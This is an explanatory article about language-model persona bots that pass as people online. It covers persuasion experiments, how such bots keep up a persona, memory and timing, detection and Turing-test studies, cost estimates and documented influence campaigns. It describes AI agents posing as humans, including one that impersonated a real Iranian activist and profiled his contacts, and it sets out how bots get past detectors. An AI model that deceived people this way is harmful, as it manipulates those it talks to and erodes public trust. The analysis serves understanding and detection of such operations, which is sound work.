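# AI persona bots that argue with people online: how they work, whether they persuade, and what they do to trust

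## What persona bots are and what people fear from them

A persona bot is an online account that passes for a person while a language model writes all its messages. The persona is an invented identity, with a name, biography, views and manner of speech that the account maintains over time. The operator usually hides the use of a language model, and usually wants something from the people the account talks to, such as a vote, a purchase or a change of mind.

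A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to write replies to whatever it receives. On its own, it can only produce text. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by registering an account, reading a thread, posting an answer and coming back when somebody responds. An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Persona bots are one of the newer tools for such operations.

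The term "persona bot" is older than the technology that made such bots practical. Bruce Schneier, in *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse* (2020), described accounts with fake names, fake biographies and sometimes AI-generated photographs, which posted propaganda only occasionally rather than constantly. He expected their successors to debate politics, write to newspapers and elected officials, and join social groups, where they would mix propaganda with ordinary talk about the group's interests.

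### What a persona bot is not

Much of the public argument about bots concerns programs simpler than persona bots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. Perhaps half were fake, and by Schneier's account, 1.3 million came from a single template with a few words swapped. In 2018, after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, simple programs posted a quarter of a million tweets declaring trust in the Saudi crown prince. Copy-and-paste bots like these can make a slogan look popular, but they cannot argue with people, and searching for repeated phrases finds them.

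Troll farms can argue because they employ people to do it. Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), cites an estimate that paid Chinese party workers, nicknamed the 50 Cent Army, write about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5% of the country's total. A person arguing with a paid troll may have no way to tell it from a persona bot. For the operator, the difference is that a troll needs wages and sleep, and can hold only a limited number of conversations at once.

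People seek out other chatbots, such as ChatGPT or companion apps. They start the conversation and know that software is answering. These chatbots may well change their users' minds, but they don't first have to overcome a stranger's wariness. A persona bot typically begins with an unsolicited message to a stranger or an uninvited reply under a post.

### From mass-produced text to false friends

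The blogger Scott Alexander sorted the fears by severity in a 2023 essay, "Mostly Skeptical Thoughts On The Chatbot Propaganda Apocalypse". The mildest is that language models will write propaganda in bulk. Alexander argued that this would change little. Alex Berenson, a prolific writer against COVID vaccines, already produces more than most people will ever read, so a million bots writing like him would have little effect. Media coverage and readers' own habits limit how many such arguments they see, and supply has long exceeded demand. Bots could tailor the arguments to liberals, parents or the elderly, but human writers already do that, and the returns diminish quickly.

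This seems right for readers who choose what they read, but less so for institutions that have to consider whatever they receive. Schneier recounts how Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a text generator to write 1,000 distinct responses to a government request for comments on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The administrators accepted them as the concerns of real people until Weiss admitted what he had done and asked for their removal.

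In Alexander's "medium bad" scenario, bots reply to people's posts and send them private messages, posing as friendly strangers with something to say about vaccines. If someone engages, the bot explains its case, answers their questions and focuses on the points where they are least sure. Berenson's articles, by contrast, cannot reach people who never looked for them or respond to objections.

In the "very bad" scenario, half of a person's online friends, whom they have known and trusted for months or years, are secretly bots that some company or movement designed to hold their interest. Most of what these friends post is good, but every so often one of them mentions a grandmother who got a COVID vaccine and died on the spot. Such posts do damage because people ordinarily work out what is reasonable by noticing what their friends believe, and the bots make no argument that anyone could rebut.

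Alexander expected little or none of this to happen. His reasons included the filters people already use against strangers and the backlash any company would face if caught doing it.

He was replying to a left-wing blogger who writes as Philosophy Bear and who worried that bots would give the wealthy more power and erode what democracy the internet has. Running language models takes expensive chips, so only the wealthy can field vast numbers of bots. Sites might charge fees to keep the bots out, but fees would also make the internet less democratic. Philosophy Bear advised logging off and building connections and organisations in real life.

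Schneier gave much the same advice but started from the opposite premise, that misinforming people is cheap and getting cheaper. He feared that foreign governments, domestic groups and candidates would all run persona bots, until political debate online consisted mostly of bots arguing with other bots. The cost matters because expensive bots would give more influence to the few who could afford them, while cheap ones would flood everyone's discussions. Schneier also doubted that the bots would tilt a debate to one side, and the best analyses he knew of had found that bots did not affect the 2016 US presidential election. He thought they were more likely to distort people's sense of what the public thinks and weaken their faith in reasoned argument, which bots can do without persuading anyone.

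### Time as the scarce ingredient

About a year before Alexander, Barnes considered how much time a persuader gets with a person. Short contacts with untrusted strangers seem to do little. Canvassing and similar efforts in the United States have small effects if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Evolution gives a reason to expect this, since people whom strangers could easily persuade would have fared badly. Friends and spouses probably have far more influence, but people have limited time to give each other personal attention. AI removes that limit. On this view, a decent persuader with unlimited time could have a very large effect, even if it were no better at persuading than a person.

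Barnes then defined what would count as success, which is rare in this debate. "Highly competent persuasion" means that someone who talks to an AI, after being warned that it may lie and can fake videos, has an even chance of trusting it above other sources for the next few days. A "companion bot" succeeds if, after some months, a person has an even chance of having bonded with it and of being swayed by it as much as by a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner. The operator must also have full control over the bot's opinions. An "assistant bot" first earns trust on everyday matters that its user can check. It succeeds if the user then has an even chance of preferring it to friends on matters they can't check and letting it filter their news.

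Barnes put the chance of the first at 15% and of the other two at 30% each, and called these "very made-up numbers". They are the odds that each becomes technically possible, given something like $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI can carry out long-range strategic plans.

None of these machines has to pass for human. Alexander's false friend is roughly Barnes's companion bot, except that it hides the fact that it is a machine. This gains it the trust that people extend to other people, but its operator stands to lose all of that trust if someone finds out.

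### Alexander's predictions for 2030

Alexander closed with forecasts, to be settled mainly by asking the readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

| Prediction for 2030 | Alexander's probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of readers say they have had a good friend for more than a month who turned out to be a chatbot, or whom they strongly suspect of being one | 95% |
| The median reader guesses that 5% or less of the people they follow on Twitter are secretly chatbots | 85% |
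| The median reader guesses 1% or less | 60% |

Together, the two Twitter forecasts imply a 25% chance that the median guess is between 1% and 5%, and a 15% chance that it is above 5%.

Alexander deserves credit for making predictions that anyone can check, but they don't quite measure what people fear. A bot friend whom nobody ever suspects would be counted as human, and the Twitter question records people's guesses about bots, which may be far from the actual number. His predictions would come true if there were no persona bots, but also if the world were full of bots that nobody could detect.

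He also gave a 45% chance that in 2030 an AI would still be unable to write a blog post as good as one of his own better ones, so he thought it slightly more likely than not that an AI could. His scepticism therefore depended on how people would respond to bots that wrote well, rather than on bots writing badly.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Asking people whether they found a bot persuasive doesn't show whether it changed their views. Earlier research had found that how persuasive a message seems rarely matches how much it persuades. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore faults OpenAI for rating its o1 model's political persuasiveness mainly by such impressions.

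Their own first experiment is a good example of the standard method. They recruited 5,198 people online and randomly assigned each to one of four conditions. Some watched a video unrelated to immigration. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower rate that state colleges charge residents. The rest discussed the same policy with a language model, which introduced itself to half of them as an AI and to the other half as a human.

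Random assignment means that the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a difference that appears later is very probably caused by the treatment. The people who watched the unrelated video are the comparison group. Their answers show what attitudes look like when nobody has tried to change them, and include any effect that the week's news or filling in a survey has on everyone.

All participants then rated three statements about immigration policy on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The persuasion effect is the difference between a treated group's average and the comparison group's. For the two chatbot groups together, it was 0.363 points, with a margin of error from about 0.31 to 0.42. A five-point scale spans four points, so this equals about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Five weeks later the effect was 0.206 points, which gives a persistence, or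 share remaining, of 57%. The teacher's video was about as persuasive as the chatbots both times.

Only 3,412 participants, about two-thirds, answered the second survey. If people the chatbot had persuaded were more likely to return, the effect would appear to last longer than it did, so the researchers tested whether dropout rates differed between the groups.

A persuasion effect in points is the average change in people's ratings, which is easy to misread as the percentage of people who changed sides. The same average change can occur with any share of people changing sides, from none to all. Suppose 100 people rate a policy from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 counts as support, and half start at 30 and half at 70. If a bot raises every rating by 3 points, the average rises by 3 and nobody changes sides. If a different bot moves five opponents from 30 to 90 and leaves everyone else where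 they were, the average also rises by 3, but 5% of people have changed sides. If all 100 had started at 49, raising every rating by 3 points would have made them all supporters.

Careful studies therefore report both measures. In the immigration experiment, support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points. Even that figure needs careful interpretation, because the researchers grouped neutral participants with opponents, so someone who moved from neutral to mild agreement counts as much as an opponent who became a full supporter.

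Barnes's more basic objection is that what people say they believe just after a conversation is a short-term signal, and may not be what they actually believe, let alone what they will act on. A follow-up survey can address the short-term problem, but it still measures only what people say.

### The links between a bot and a changed mind

Chen and colleagues, borrowing a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, note that a voter must receive a message before accepting it, and that nearly all research on AI persuasion has studied acceptance. Participants in an experiment have agreed to sit through the message, but people online have no obligation to hear a stranger out.

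More steps are needed for a persona bot to change someone's mind. Somebody must build the bot, and the platform must not have removed it. A person must then notice the bot and answer it, the conversation must persuade them, and the effect must last.

Some invented figures show how the links combine. Suppose bots write to 100,000 people, half of them read the message, and 2% of those readers reply, giving 1,000 conversations. If each conversation has the full effect from the immigration experiment, 9 points fading to 5 after five weeks, the average attitude among the 100,000 will have moved by about 0.05 points by then. If 20% of readers reply, the figure is 0.5. Getting ten times as many replies therefore helps the operator as much as making the bot ten times as persuasive, and may be much easier or much harder.

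The calculation holds only if people who answer strangers are as easy to persuade as people who take surveys, which may not be true. It also leaves out people who read a public reply but never write back. And one operator running many personas can create synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree, without any conversation. In those cases a bot can skip the third link, but it still has to exist, be noticed, persuade, and have a lasting effect.

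## How a bot keeps up a persona and a conversation

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so other software has to make the account look like one continuous person. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, lists five components: the model, a persona description, a memory, a layer that chooses what to do next, and connections to the platforms. The bot also needs pictures if its account is meant to show a face.

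| Part | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona description | Biography, opinions, manner of speech | Text that the model reads before every reply | Readers don't notice the traits |
| Memory | Earlier exchanges | The details that matter for the next reply | Contradictions, drift |
| Choice of conversation | Recent posts and notifications | A decision to reply, post, like, follow or wait | Harping on one subject, regular timing |
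| Written reply | Persona, memories, the thread so far | A short message | Sameness, wrong tone, refusal |
| Pictures and voice | A description of the invented person | A portrait, a video or speech | Details that don't match, unnatural speech |

*Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) describes an early working system. The research team, at the University of Southern California, ran bots on a private server of Mastodon, a social network that resembles Twitter, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write the bots' posts. Students spent 20 minutes there discussing an invented ballot measure, Proposition 86, which would bar children under 13 from social media. They typically shared the server with five bots and five members of the research team. The team had instructed the bots to spread five falsehoods about the measure, while its own members posted only true statements in favour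 of it.

### The persona description

Each bot had a persona of about 100 words, and the model made up other details during the conversation. When someone wrote that children under 13 shouldn't be on social media every day, a bot called Avery disagreed, saying "social media is where I found my people" and suggesting a lonely childhood that wasn't in its persona.

People may not notice the traits an operator writes into a persona. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to build eight charity fundraising bots, one for every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. They asked 193 people to chat with one bot each for three minutes and then name its traits, and they counted "not sure" as a wrong answer. People recognised optimism or pessimism 89% of the time and an emotional or rational style 74% of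 the time, but authority or submissiveness only 59% of the time. Submissiveness was especially hard to recognise in optimistic bots, perhaps because optimism sounds confident. Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to an optimistic, submissive bot called it submissive.

### Memory and drift

A bot also needs a memory to keep details like Avery's childhood consistent. Once the model has made up a detail, the software has to save it and give it back to the model, or a later reply may contradict it. Doshi and colleagues' bots could refer back to their earlier exchanges, which is easy after 20 minutes. After six months, the software would have to pick out the few old messages that matter. If it missed one, the account might repeat a question that the other person had already answered.

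Drift is a slower failure, in which the persona fades even though the model still reads its description before every reply. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift with a fixed set of questions about the persona. The software asks the model these questions at the start and again before every turn, in a separate request so that the answers never enter the conversation. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The more these numbers differ from those for the first answers, the more the persona has drifted.

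*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises several findings on drift. In one, Li and colleagues had the model LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. In another, Baltaji and colleagues found that instructing interacting models to debate made their personas less stable, which is a problem for anyone building bots to argue.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how closely models kept to their default character, a helpful assistant. They stayed close to it when a simulated user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted far from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. A bot posing as a close friend would have many emotional conversations, so its operator may have trouble keeping it in character. But the study measured drift from the default character, and an invented persona might be more or less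 stable. None of these experiments followed a persona for months, though a bot would have to keep one up that long to pass convincingly as a friend.

### Choosing where to speak

Doshi and colleagues' bots worked in a loop. Each bot fetched about 30 recent posts and any notifications, and dealt with the notifications first. The model then wrote out its reasoning about the conversation so far. If it had something to add, the bot posted, replied, liked or followed. Otherwise, the bot went back to checking for posts and notifications.

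The bots' weakness was that they would discuss nothing but Proposition 86. When a researcher reminisced about paper, scissors and glue sticks, a bot called Luca answered that not everyone "vibes with old school crafts" and turned the conversation back to social media. Each reply was plausible on its own, but Doshi and colleagues concede that the bots seem "a bit robotic" to someone reading a whole session.

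Timing can also reveal bots. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which presents a detector for language-model bots, notes that these bots often post and reply in more regular patterns than people do. The detector measures this regularity with file compression, since a repetitive sequence of actions shrinks more than a varied one. A platform can look for such patterns in an account's whole history, but someone reading a single reply can't see them.

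### The written reply

Olejnik tested whether small models, with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), could write in character. Models of that size run on a high-end home computer, and anyone can download many of them. Operators have a reason to use them, because companies that host larger models can detect misuse and block it.

Olejnik gave four models the same eight personas, each with an ideology, a communication style, a tone and a stance. The models replied to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In each discussion, each model wrote two separate replies as each persona, one to the original post and one to the comment that the poster had picked as the most convincing, for a total of 11,520 replies. One of the four models, Qwen3-30B, gave each reply three ratings from 1 to 5 for how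 well its style, tone and political stance matched the persona. The average is the reply's persona fidelity.

Average fidelity ranged from about 3.9 to 4.4, depending on the model, the task and whether the judge saw the discussion. The persona affected fidelity more than the model did. Two personas, one sarcastic and one condescending, scored about half a point lower when the judge could see what they were replying to, while a warm and moderate one scored higher. The models never refused to write a reply, but they were poor at keeping to the 300-character target. Even the best of them came within a fifth of it in only 25% of replies to posts and 59% of replies to comments.

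Arguing made the bots more extreme. The judge marked 42–64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies to original posts as strongly ideological, depending on the model. For replies to counter-arguments, the range rose to 69–85%.

Qwen3-30B graded its own replies, but they received the lowest average fidelity of the four, which suggests it did not favor itself. A larger problem is that every trial consisted of a single reply, although Olejnik concludes that small models can sustain a persona across conversations and over time. The experiment shows that models can adopt a persona, but it did not test whether they can maintain one, which is harder.

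Olejnik also suggests that being too consistent from topic to topic might reveal that a commenter is a bot. This could be a useful test, but the study rated no human commenters, and many real people with strong politics sound the same on every subject.

There is better evidence that tone gives bots away. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine downloadable models imitate real users' replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained software to tell the imitations from human writing. At first, the software was right at least 85% of the time. Refining the imitations lowered its accuracy to 70–80%, but the less detectable replies were also less like what the real users had said. Toxicity and emotional language were among the most consistent differences from human writing. Eight of the nine models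 were small, though the large one did not seem more human.

### Faces and voices

People are also poor at recognising synthetic pictures. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reviews experiments in which accuracy was often close to chance. Nightingale and Farid found that people could rate synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones. Bray and colleagues found that people's confidence in their judgements of faces only weakly predicted whether they were right. Training did improve accuracy in one study of synthetic faces. An account with years of photographs is harder to fake than a single portrait, because the photographs must all show the same face, in places that fit the biography.

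Machines have been much less convincing in speech, which a bot needs for phone and video calls. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best AI speech system to be human 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real speakers. The systems included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones may do better.

### Whether people can tell

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) had one person chat by text with two strangers at once, a human and a machine, and then pick the human. The study began with 284 people and 1,023 games of up to five minutes. They told all the language models to pass for human and also gave some the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Games in a later round, with 205 people, lasted 15 minutes. The table shows how often people picked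 the machine as the human.

| Machine | Five minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A rate of 50% means people did no better than chance at telling the bot from a human. With a persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. Without one, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a chatbot about 60 years old. Jones and Bergen attribute this to people comparing a stranger with their idea of how a machine talks. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

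More time didn't help the judges, although the longer conversations had a median of 22 messages instead of about eight per game. Nor did knowing about language models or frequently using chatbots. This seems to conflict with research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which found that people in general were right only 50–52% of the time about AI-written self-presentations, but that people who used language models daily for writing recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Both results could be correct, since a long text gives a practised reader many more clues than a few short messages.

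People on social media mostly read threads without questioning the people in them. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people real Reddit discussions alongside discussions written entirely by a model. They picked the real one 61% of the time overall, 66% when GPT-4o had written the other and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. The models had no personas, so people may do worse against bots that have them. The most accurate participants said the artificial threads lacked humour and sarcasm, were too formal and contained too much agreement.

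In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) moved the Turing test into group chats. The 17 people and 19 models chatted in groups of four for three minutes at a time, and people still sometimes mistook the models for humans.

A bot could also imitate someone its target already knows. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors from ten years of that author's messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. Participants picked the system over a friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results could be luck.

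Personas mislead language models as well as people, but not every detector. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick the human in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one. The people who had played those games were right 69% and 40% of the time, respectively. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in word choice, was right 89% of the time overall, and personas made little difference to its accuracy.

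That result came from pairs that always included a human, but a platform has to judge accounts one at a time. On single transcripts, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77%. If it were equally accurate on people and bots, and 5% of accounts were bots, about 85% of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

In most of these tests, people knew they were looking for a machine. The students in Doshi and colleagues' trial did not, and they showed no suspicion in their remarks during the sessions or in their survey answers. Those who tried to name the bots afterwards were mostly wrong, though the trial was small and preliminary. People outside a laboratory can check an account's history or ask a mutual friend. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says people should be much less confident that they are talking to a human, which seems right for short chats with strangers.

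### What a personality does to the listener

A persona helps a bot pass for human, but the persona's personality may have little effect on what people decide. In Genç and colleagues' main experiment, 360 people chatted for three minutes with one of the eight fundraisers, which asked for money for an invented wildlife charity. They then said how much of a virtual €10 they would give. Donations did not differ significantly among the eight personalities.

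Pessimistic bots raised slightly more in donations than optimistic ones, even though people trusted them less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them. The difference in donations was borderline statistically significant. Across all the bots, each extra point of trust was associated with about €0.97 more in donations, but people who already cared about wildlife may have been more willing both to trust the bots and to donate. Everyone talked to a bot, so the experiment can't show whether any of the bots increased donations.

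### What a conversation costs

Companies that host language models charge by the token, a piece of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. But the model reads far more than it writes, because it rereads the persona, the saved memories and the whole conversation before each reply. Suppose the persona and memories take 1,050 tokens, each message from the other person 50, and each reply 150. Over ten turns, the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,500. Over 20 turns, it writes twice as much but reads three times as much, 60,000 tokens.

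A ten-turn conversation therefore costs 20,000 times the input price plus 1,500 times the output price. Prices vary and change often, so the prices below are round, assumed figures.

| Model | Assumed price per million tokens, read / written | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap open model | $0.10 / $0.40 | $0.0020 | $0.0006 | $0.0026 |
| Leading model | $5 / $25 | $0.1000 | $0.0375 | $0.1375 |

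For comparison, Genç and colleagues paid their participants £2.40, or about $3, for ten minutes, to match the legal minimum wage in their country. At that rate, a person who needed ten minutes for the same conversation would cost about 22 times as much as the leading model and more than 1,000 times as much as the cheap one. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the reading price would have to reach about $110 per million tokens before the person became cheaper. A worker could narrow the gap by handling several chats at once, but would need about 22 to match even the leading model's cost.

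The sum leaves out the cost of messages that get no answer. In the earlier hypothetical example, bots wrote to 100 people for every conversation they got. An opening message from the leading model costs just under a cent, so the 99 unanswered messages cost about 92 cents, more than six times as much as the conversation. A paid worker would also have to write opening messages that get no answer.

It also leaves out accounts, the phone numbers needed to register them, pictures, the operator's time and losses to bans. If an account cost $1 and lasted for five conversations, it would add 20 cents to the cost of each, which is more than the leading model's tokens cost and about 77 times the cost of the cheap model's. An operator with a cheap model would then spend far more on accounts than on generating the bots' text.

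## Campaigns found so far and how far they reached

Most of the operations that companies and researchers have exposed used bots that only posted messages or commented under other accounts' posts. A bot can leave thousands of such comments without reading any replies. There are few known cases of bots arguing with people, which requires them to read replies and respond. Language models are now so cheap that cost alone gives operators little reason not to do this.

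Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described one of the first documented networks, a group of 1,140 Twitter accounts they called fox8. The accounts mostly posted rather than arguing with people. They promoted cryptocurrency and apparently used ChatGPT to write their posts. Some exposed the network by carelessly posting ChatGPT's refusals, which included its description of itself as an AI language model. The US Justice Department (2024) later announced a search of 968 accounts that Russian actors had used for an "AI-enhanced" bot farm.

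Also in 2024, people on Bluesky, another Twitter-like network, noticed bots that politely disagreed with strangers. This was closer to arguing, but a bot that disagrees with someone is still only commenting unless it also answers their response.

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed an influence-for-hire service that ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. The service used Anthropic's model Claude to write the personas' comments and to decide when each one should comment, like or share. None of their content went viral. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but a bot could engage with an account just by liking a post, even if the account's owner never noticed.

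### Posting

In most of the influence cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the operators used Claude to write or edit text. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used it to invent news stories and slant real ones for about 70 fake news sites, each paired with an account on X. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and their political slant depended on which customer was paying. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to supply livestreams with false news. He or she used a program called "fake_news_3.py" that produced 15 headlines and three full stories at a time. A Kenyan operator used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50 that were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same template to advertise shops.

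States ran similar campaigns with more staff. Three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to write manuals and campaign plans as well as content. An operator that Anthropic links to United Arab Emirates officials ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council.

Some of these operators built elaborate personas but did not use them to converse with people. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that promoted an invented think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its made-up analysts and journalists had AI-generated portraits, biographies and videos in which the same faces spoke to the camera. In April 2026, The New York Times, in an article quoted by Currier (2026), reported on hundreds of pro-Trump avatars that also spoke to the camera and posted rapidly about abortion, the war in Iran and the "radical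 left".

### Mass commenting

The largest commenting network in Meta's report came from Israel and apparently worked for several clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Some of these posed as local news sources, activists or religious organisations in countries including France, Britain and Togo. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write comments that suited each post, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". Most of the comments were on the network's own posts, to make them look popular and get them shown to more people. Only a small cluster commented in local Facebook groups, on the New York mayoral campaign.

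The Malaysian platform in Anthropic's report was also built to simulate popularity. A technology company in Istanbul sold access to it and advertised it as "military-grade". The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, which behaved like ordinary ones for a while before being put to use, and it combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician should get, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. The accounts were used mainly to inflate such numbers, which doesn't require conversation. Claude was used mainly to write the control software, rewrite news and invent dossiers on opponents.

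OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that relied on short comments and cartoons. In one, the operators posed as ordinary Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs. The operators often asked for comments in bulk, with a character limit and a colloquial tone. In a more personal effort, they posed as Chinese immigrants and drafted messages to a YouTuber, hoping to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of US policy. OpenAI needs data centres and so has a stake in the dispute over them, but it didn't exaggerate the campaigns' success, giving them the lowest possible rating for reach.

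The Burke Institute's operators also replied to real people on the newsletter site Substack. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), these replies covered a range of topics and typically ended by asking the person to follow the institute. This made them more like advertisements than attempts to start an argument.

### Conversations with real people

In the clearest case of sustained conversation, an AI agent posed as a real activist. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an Iranian opposition group, and to its political front, the NCRI. The operators had the agent copy the activist's Telegram account and told it, in Persian, that it was now that person. It read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they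 were talking to an AI-assisted account.

This setup avoids some of the hardest problems a persona bot faces, because the agent did not need an invented biography and the contacts already trusted the man it was imitating. The agent platform also kept long-term memory files, including lists of banned words and approved sources, so the work could continue without a person directing every session. The operators then analysed about 52,000 messages from the conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also used the impersonation accounts to send a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic does not indicate whether anyone changed their mind, and for people inside Iran the profiles may have been a greater danger than the attempts at persuasion.

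In another case, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Anthropic considers the operator aligned with the Chinese government. Claude drafted the recruitment messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an expert who checked the messages for mistakes. The exchanges went on for several days, but the operator was offering money for information, so the case provides little evidence about persuasion by argument.

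Neither operation sent large numbers of bots to argue with strangers. Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen hostile actors use agents at scale, though it was watching for this. On 18 September, The New York Times reported on campaigns that Iran, China and Israeli firms were running with agents, but an agent can run a whole publishing operation without arguing with anyone. The best-documented case of bots arguing with unsuspecting strangers is still an experiment that university researchers ran on Reddit.

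### The Breakout Scale

Companies often rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It measures how far an operation's content has spread beyond the accounts and communities where it started.

| Category | What it takes | Operations with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan posts; Chinese comments on data centres and tariffs |
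| 2 | It appears on several platforms without breaking out, or breaks out on only one | LKM's news sites; the Malaysian platform; the MEK-aligned campaign; Iranian comments |
| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms | The Burke Institute (lower end); Bangladeshi false news; the Iranian institutions; the Emirati campaign |
| 4 | Media outside social networks carry it | Iranian articles; radio in the Central African Republic |
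| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these |

In May 2024, OpenAI described the first five operations it had disrupted, and none rated above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The operations that received high ratings more recently barely used persona bots, so those ratings don't show that persona bots have become much more effective.

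A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary group Wagner reportedly created in 2017. The station already had listeners, so the operator did not have to build an audience.

The other two come from an OpenAI report of October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles in small and medium outlets under seven invented bylines. A byline is also a persona, but it only has to convince an editor once. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little response. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, a useful comparison because the operators and the period were the same.

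Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They apparently controlled a sham research centre through an invented woman called Mia Clark, and its employees in Latin America did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was the employees' own research. The operators also claimed to have sent schools a fake email from an education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. This hoax would not have required AI. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

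Another weakness of the scale as a measure of persona bots is that companies seem to apply it differently. OpenAI gave the Burke Institute a low 3 because some signs suggested that real audiences had picked up its content. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

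More importantly, the scale measures how far content travels. A bot that privately persuaded 500 people could stay in category 1 or 2 if none of them passed the message on, while a false story that appeared in a newspaper would get a 4 even if it convinced nobody. The MEK-aligned campaign held the most personal conversations of any operation in the table, but it got the same rating as LKM's little-read news sites.

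### Followers, views and real people

The figures operators collect about themselves are the least reliable. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of likes and views for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify these numbers, and artificial views were one of the services for sale. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably because their superiors liked to hear of successes.

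Follower counts are visible on the platform, but they can mislead too. OpenAI found that Focus Lens News, an X account in an operation it rated a low 2, had 17,000 followers. Someone had created the account under another name in November 2014, posted for three days, then left it silent until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of accounts that an operator has taken over from someone else, so the followers may never have chosen to follow Focus Lens News. The Israeli network's Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers, but an operation that uses bots to inflate engagement might also inflate its follower counts.

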